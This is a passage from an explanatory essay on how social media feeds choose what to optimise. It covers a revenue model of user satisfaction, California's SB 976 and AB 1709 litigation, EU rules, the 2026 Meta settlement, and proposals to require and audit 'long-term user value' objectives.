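- Friction, c, makes it harder to win back someone who has stopped. That person returns at each step with probability (1 − c) × f(x).
- The discount factor, γ, is how much the company values revenue at one step compared with the step before.

If satisfaction stays at x and each use earns 1, the company's long-run revenue is:

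long-run revenue = 1/(1 − γF)

F = f + (1 − f) × γg/(1 − γ(1 − g)), where g = (1 − c)f

F is the probability of continued use, adjusted upward because some people who stop will come back. If nobody comes back, F equals f.

In one of the paper's examples, a lukewarm user has a 60% chance of continuing, an enthusiastic user has a 99% chance, and γ is 0.9. Suppose the app can either give up 3.8 in revenue on the first use to make a lukewarm user enthusiastic, for instance through a large discount, or take an extra 3.8 from the user immediately and lose them for good.

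| Company's strategy | Long-run revenue if people easily come back (c = 0) | Long-run revenue if leaving is final (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the user lukewarm | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Give up 3.8 to make the user enthusiastic | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Squeeze the user once | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The company does best by keeping people lukewarm if they easily come back after leaving, but by making them enthusiastic if leaving is final. When leaving is final, its best possible revenue is 5.4 instead of 6.4, but its users are more satisfied.

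For small changes, the key quantity is what Calvano and colleagues call modified demand elasticity, the proportional increase in F from a small increase in satisfaction. With revenue of 1 per use, the benefit to the company is:

gain in long-run revenue per unit of satisfaction = (long-run revenue)² × γF × elasticity

The benefit is much larger for users who are already loyal. If users who leave never return and γ is 0.9, raising the chance of continued use from 60% to 60.6% adds 0.026 to long-run revenue. The same proportional increase from 90%, to 90.9%, adds 0.234, about nine times as much.

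Calvano and colleagues also prove that if users are valuable enough and responsive enough to satisfaction, a company loses money by leaving their satisfaction below a given level for more than a small share of the time. The more responsive users are, the less revenue each has to bring in for this to hold. The theorem does not give the constants needed to calculate the threshold for a real company.

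The model also complicates the usual argument that competition forces companies to maximise engagement. An app with a more addictive rival has higher friction, because people who switch to the rival are less likely to return. That can give the app a stronger reason to satisfy its users. The paper doesn't analyse what happens when several apps choose their strategies at once.

The company has much less reason to serve people who return out of habit or because their friends are there, since their satisfaction has little effect on whether they come back. Short product tests can also miss the benefit, because the cost of 3.8 appears immediately while the additional revenue arrives over many later uses.

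### Limits on the data a feed may use

Legislators have mostly tried to change feeds without specifying a new objective. California's SB 976 (2024) restricts feeds that use information about the viewer or their device to choose or rank other users' posts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a platform that knows a user is a minor needs a parent's verified consent to show them such a feed. The platform must also let parents limit their child's time on the feed, with a default of one hour a day. From 1 January 2027, platforms must assess whether users are minors. Teenagers can still search, view posts from creators they have asked to see, and exchange private messages.

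SB 976 restricts personalised feeds for minors, whatever they optimise. The law calls these "addictive feeds", but its definition doesn't mention addiction or engagement. It would normally require consent for a feed that used a teenager's data to rank videos by whether the teenager would later be glad to have watched them, but not for a list of the most-clicked videos that was the same for everyone. New York's SAFE for Kids Act similarly limits the personal data that platforms can use to recommend posts to minors.

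California has since gone further with AB 1709. KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026) reports that the bill prohibits features such as endless scrolling and autoplay for children under 16. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, and Meta, Google and TikTok sued on 4 November 2026, according to *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* by EPIC, a privacy group that supports the law.

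The same three companies had already challenged SB 976 under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. They argued that a personalised feed expresses a message, roughly that the company thinks the user will find these posts interesting. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law while the case continues. He accepted that a company expresses a view when it removes hate speech, but ruled that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror" of users' own interests. He also rejected the argument that people express something when they tell an algorithm to maximise engagement.

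Later that month he refused to suspend the law during the companies' appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). The companies then asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to block the law. California filed papers there defending it on 6 October, MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports.

A feed reflects the company's choices as well as the user's interests, so the comparison with a mirror is only partly right. Changing the weight on comments, for example, can reverse the order of two posts even when the user and the predictions stay the same. Davila answers that choosing a goal for an algorithm is not the same as choosing what to say. If the appeals court accepts this, legislators may find it easier to restrict engagement ranking than ranking by editorial quality. A company that promotes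 posts it considers informative is judging their content, and would have a stronger claim to protection.

Critics also object on behalf of teenagers. Clay Calvert (2026) argues in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights* that the ruling makes it harder for minors to find lawful content they enjoy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation told the appeals court that SB 976 violates teenagers' own right to receive speech (Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*).

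The law removes no posts, and teenagers can still search for what they want, as its supporters can point out. But search only helps people who know what to look for, and YouTube alone has 20 billion videos. The objection is strongest for a teenager whose parents would refuse consent and who wouldn't know which terms or accounts to look for. It would be weaker against a law that allowed personalisation but restricted what platforms could optimise it for.

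### Choice and risk in the European Union

According to Moehring and colleagues, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommenders. Those with more than 45 million users in the EU must also offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling. These larger platforms have to reduce serious risks that their algorithms create, such as the spread of disinformation or harm to vulnerable people, and submit to independent audits.

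The right to a feed without profiling leaves the objective of the ordinary feed unchanged. Like other controls, it will probably have little effect on the many people who keep the default. The duty to reduce risk could change the objective more directly. If auditors found that ranking by watch time pushed diet videos toward people with eating disorders, a platform might have to change its formula, even if nobody asked for a different feed.

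The duty to disclose had produced little information about objectives by March 2025. Moehring and colleagues found that platforms mostly listed the signals they used without saying how much each counted. A list that includes both likes and survey answers is compatible with almost any objective. Only TikTok and Snap gave any information about the weights, and both said that engagement counted most. No platform disclosed the metrics it used to judge whether its recommender was working.

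### Liability for design

Courts can also make a company pay for the harm its design causes. In the United States, the main obstacle is Section 230, a law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs have had some success avoiding it by suing over a product's design instead of the posts. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, the Ninth Circuit let plaintiffs sue over a filter that displayed how fast a user was moving, and in *Anderson v. TikTok*, another appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous challenge video.

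In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit let about 2,400 lawsuits over social media addiction continue, but it did not decide how Section 230 applies to them (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). A California state appeals court, however, refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts (Law360, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

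Companies have sometimes had to choose between two defences. Section 230 may protect a feed that is only other people's speech, while the First Amendment may protect a feed that is the company's own speech. Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a law firm's analysis, suggests that Davila's ruling casts doubt on this trade-off. A company could lose Section 230 protection because it designed the feed, and also be denied First Amendment protection because the design expresses nothing.

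The largest case so far, over the states' claims against Meta, went to trial in federal court on 18 August 2026. The states alleged that Meta designed features of Facebook and Instagram that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers, and misled the public about the risks. Meta denied the allegations. Eight days after the trial began, 51 attorneys general announced a proposed settlement, subject to court approval, according to the California Attorney General.

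For users under 18, the agreement would set a default limit of two hours a day and block access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent could lift either restriction (Michigan Public, 2026). Meta would also have to offer minors a feed without personalisation and hide like counts on their posts. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) notes that a court could enforce these terms, whereas Meta could abandon a voluntary policy at any time.

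None of the reported terms requires Meta to change what its personalised feed maximises, so Meta can still rank by engagement within the two-hour limit. The time limits for teenagers will probably have more effect than the optional feed, because they apply unless a parent changes them.

The settlement payment gives Meta only a modest incentive to choose a different objective. Scientific American reports that Meta would pay roughly $12.7 billion over ten years, while Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) gives $12.19 billion. At the higher figure, the average annual payment would be about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* reports as $201 billion. Meta would owe the same amount whatever it does next, so the payment matters mainly as a warning about future lawsuits.

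Meta would pay another $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok accepted similar protections, including a one-hour daily limit, and matched the payment. Meta says its protections will have a real effect only if competitors adopt them too. That argument suits a company facing new limits, but it is plausible, because people who spent less time on Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 experiment spent more time on other apps. If a rule covered the whole industry, a platform that adopted protections would lose less of its users' time to competitors.

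New Mexico, which beat Meta at trial in 2026, and Florida are not part of the settlement. New Mexico's attorney general says the settlement omits protections his state had already won (Gioino, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, 2026). Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts also continue (EPIC, *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms*, 2026).

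### Is the science strong enough?

Both the lawsuits and the laws behind them are open to a scientific objection, because changes to ranking usually have very small average effects on well-being, and a link between heavy use and depression doesn't show which causes the other. Two findings by California's legislature, for example, don't isolate the effect of a ranking formula. The legislature cited a report by the US Surgeon General that associates social media with poor sleep, depression and self-harm, and it also found that more than a third of 13- to 17-year-olds report using social media "constantly".

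Plaintiffs can answer that a small average effect doesn't rule out serious harm to a particular person, and that most of these experiments tested adults. This is correct, but it also makes individual cases harder to decide, because a court can't observe how the same teenager would have fared with a different feed.

The evidence for unwanted use is stronger than that for mental illness, because the experiment on digital addiction randomly assigned incentives and time limits, although again to adults. That evidence supports rules that help people limit their use more than claims that a ranking formula caused someone's depression. It doesn't show that removing personalisation would make feeds safer. Chronological feeds reduce use, but they contained more untrustworthy content in some experiments, and Moehring and colleagues warn that they reward accounts that post constantly.

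### A duty to serve long-term value

Moehring and colleagues would allow personalisation and some use of engagement data, but would push companies toward a different objective, "long-term user value". The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines this in terms of people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences. To claim that it serves these preferences, a company would need evidence of what users say they want, such as their settings or survey answers. For users who haven't answered, it could use predictions based on the answers of those who have, but clicks alone would not be sufficient evidence.

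The proposal for the United States has three main parts:

- **Disclosure.** Platforms would publish the data and weights their recommenders use, the metrics they use for long-term value, and the metrics they use to judge the responsible teams.
- **Choices and defaults.** Every platform would offer at least one recommender designed for long-term value. Minors would get it by default, or a feed without personalisation if the platform knew too little about what serves them.
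- **Long experiments.** Platforms would continuously keep some users without new changes for at least 12 months, publish the overall results, and let an independent auditor check them.

Outside the United States, where the authors expect fewer legal obstacles, they would make long-term value the default for adults too.

This proposal targets the incentives more directly than SB 976. If a company had to publish that it judges its teams by time spent, investors, users and regulators could see the conflict with its stated aims. But companies would have considerable freedom to define long-term value on their own platforms, which would make the duty flexible and harder to enforce.

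### Can a regulator verify an objective?

An auditor with access to the live system could check whether it uses the published weights, but this would not be enough to identify the objective. The same weights can serve different aims, and they can leave out part of the system. For example, Kuaishou's EASQ uses questionnaire answers to train its main model, so the final formula contains no separate weight for them. Another company could train its model to favour longer sessions in the same way, and the published weights would not show it.

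Launch decisions would be more revealing. If a company ran 40 tests in which one version of a feed got more viewing time and the other got better survey answers, and it launched the version with more viewing time in 36 of them, it would be pursuing viewing time, even if its stated policy is different. A 2024 Minnesota law would provide part of the record needed to check this. Moehring and colleagues report that it requires platforms to disclose all product experiments on more than 1,000 users, including any negative effects. A company could still avoid awkward results by running fewer surveys, so a regulator would have to specify some of the measurements.

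Disclosure rules can also face constitutional challenges. The Ninth Circuit found that another California law, which required platforms to report how they moderate categories such as hate speech, probably violated the First Amendment. Companies would probably also challenge a requirement to publish numerical weights, even though it would not make them explain their views on controversial speech.

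Long holdout experiments would let a regulator test outcomes without establishing anyone's intentions. If users who had not received the past year's changes reported fewer regrets than everyone else, those changes probably made the product worse. The comparison would not show whether the product was already bad a year earlier, and it would miss effects on what publishers write. The result would also depend on the survey question, and a company could choose one that it expected to produce a flattering answer.

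The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests surveys of users' regret, run by outsiders, as a further check. In a 2024 Harris Poll that Moehring and colleagues cite, almost half of Generation Z users wished that TikTok, X and Snapchat had never been invented, while far fewer said this of YouTube or Netflix. A platform can't choose the wording of such a poll. But the answers concern the whole product, including who else uses it, so they can't show that the ranking formula caused the regret.

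YouTube is a useful test of the proposal. In the SB 976 case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that a YouTube vice president described the company's recommender as "optimized for long-term user satisfaction". YouTube would therefore already comply with a law that only required companies to declare such an objective. If the law also required a year-long experiment with questions chosen by someone else, a regulator could at least find out whether YouTube's latest changes had left its users more satisfied.
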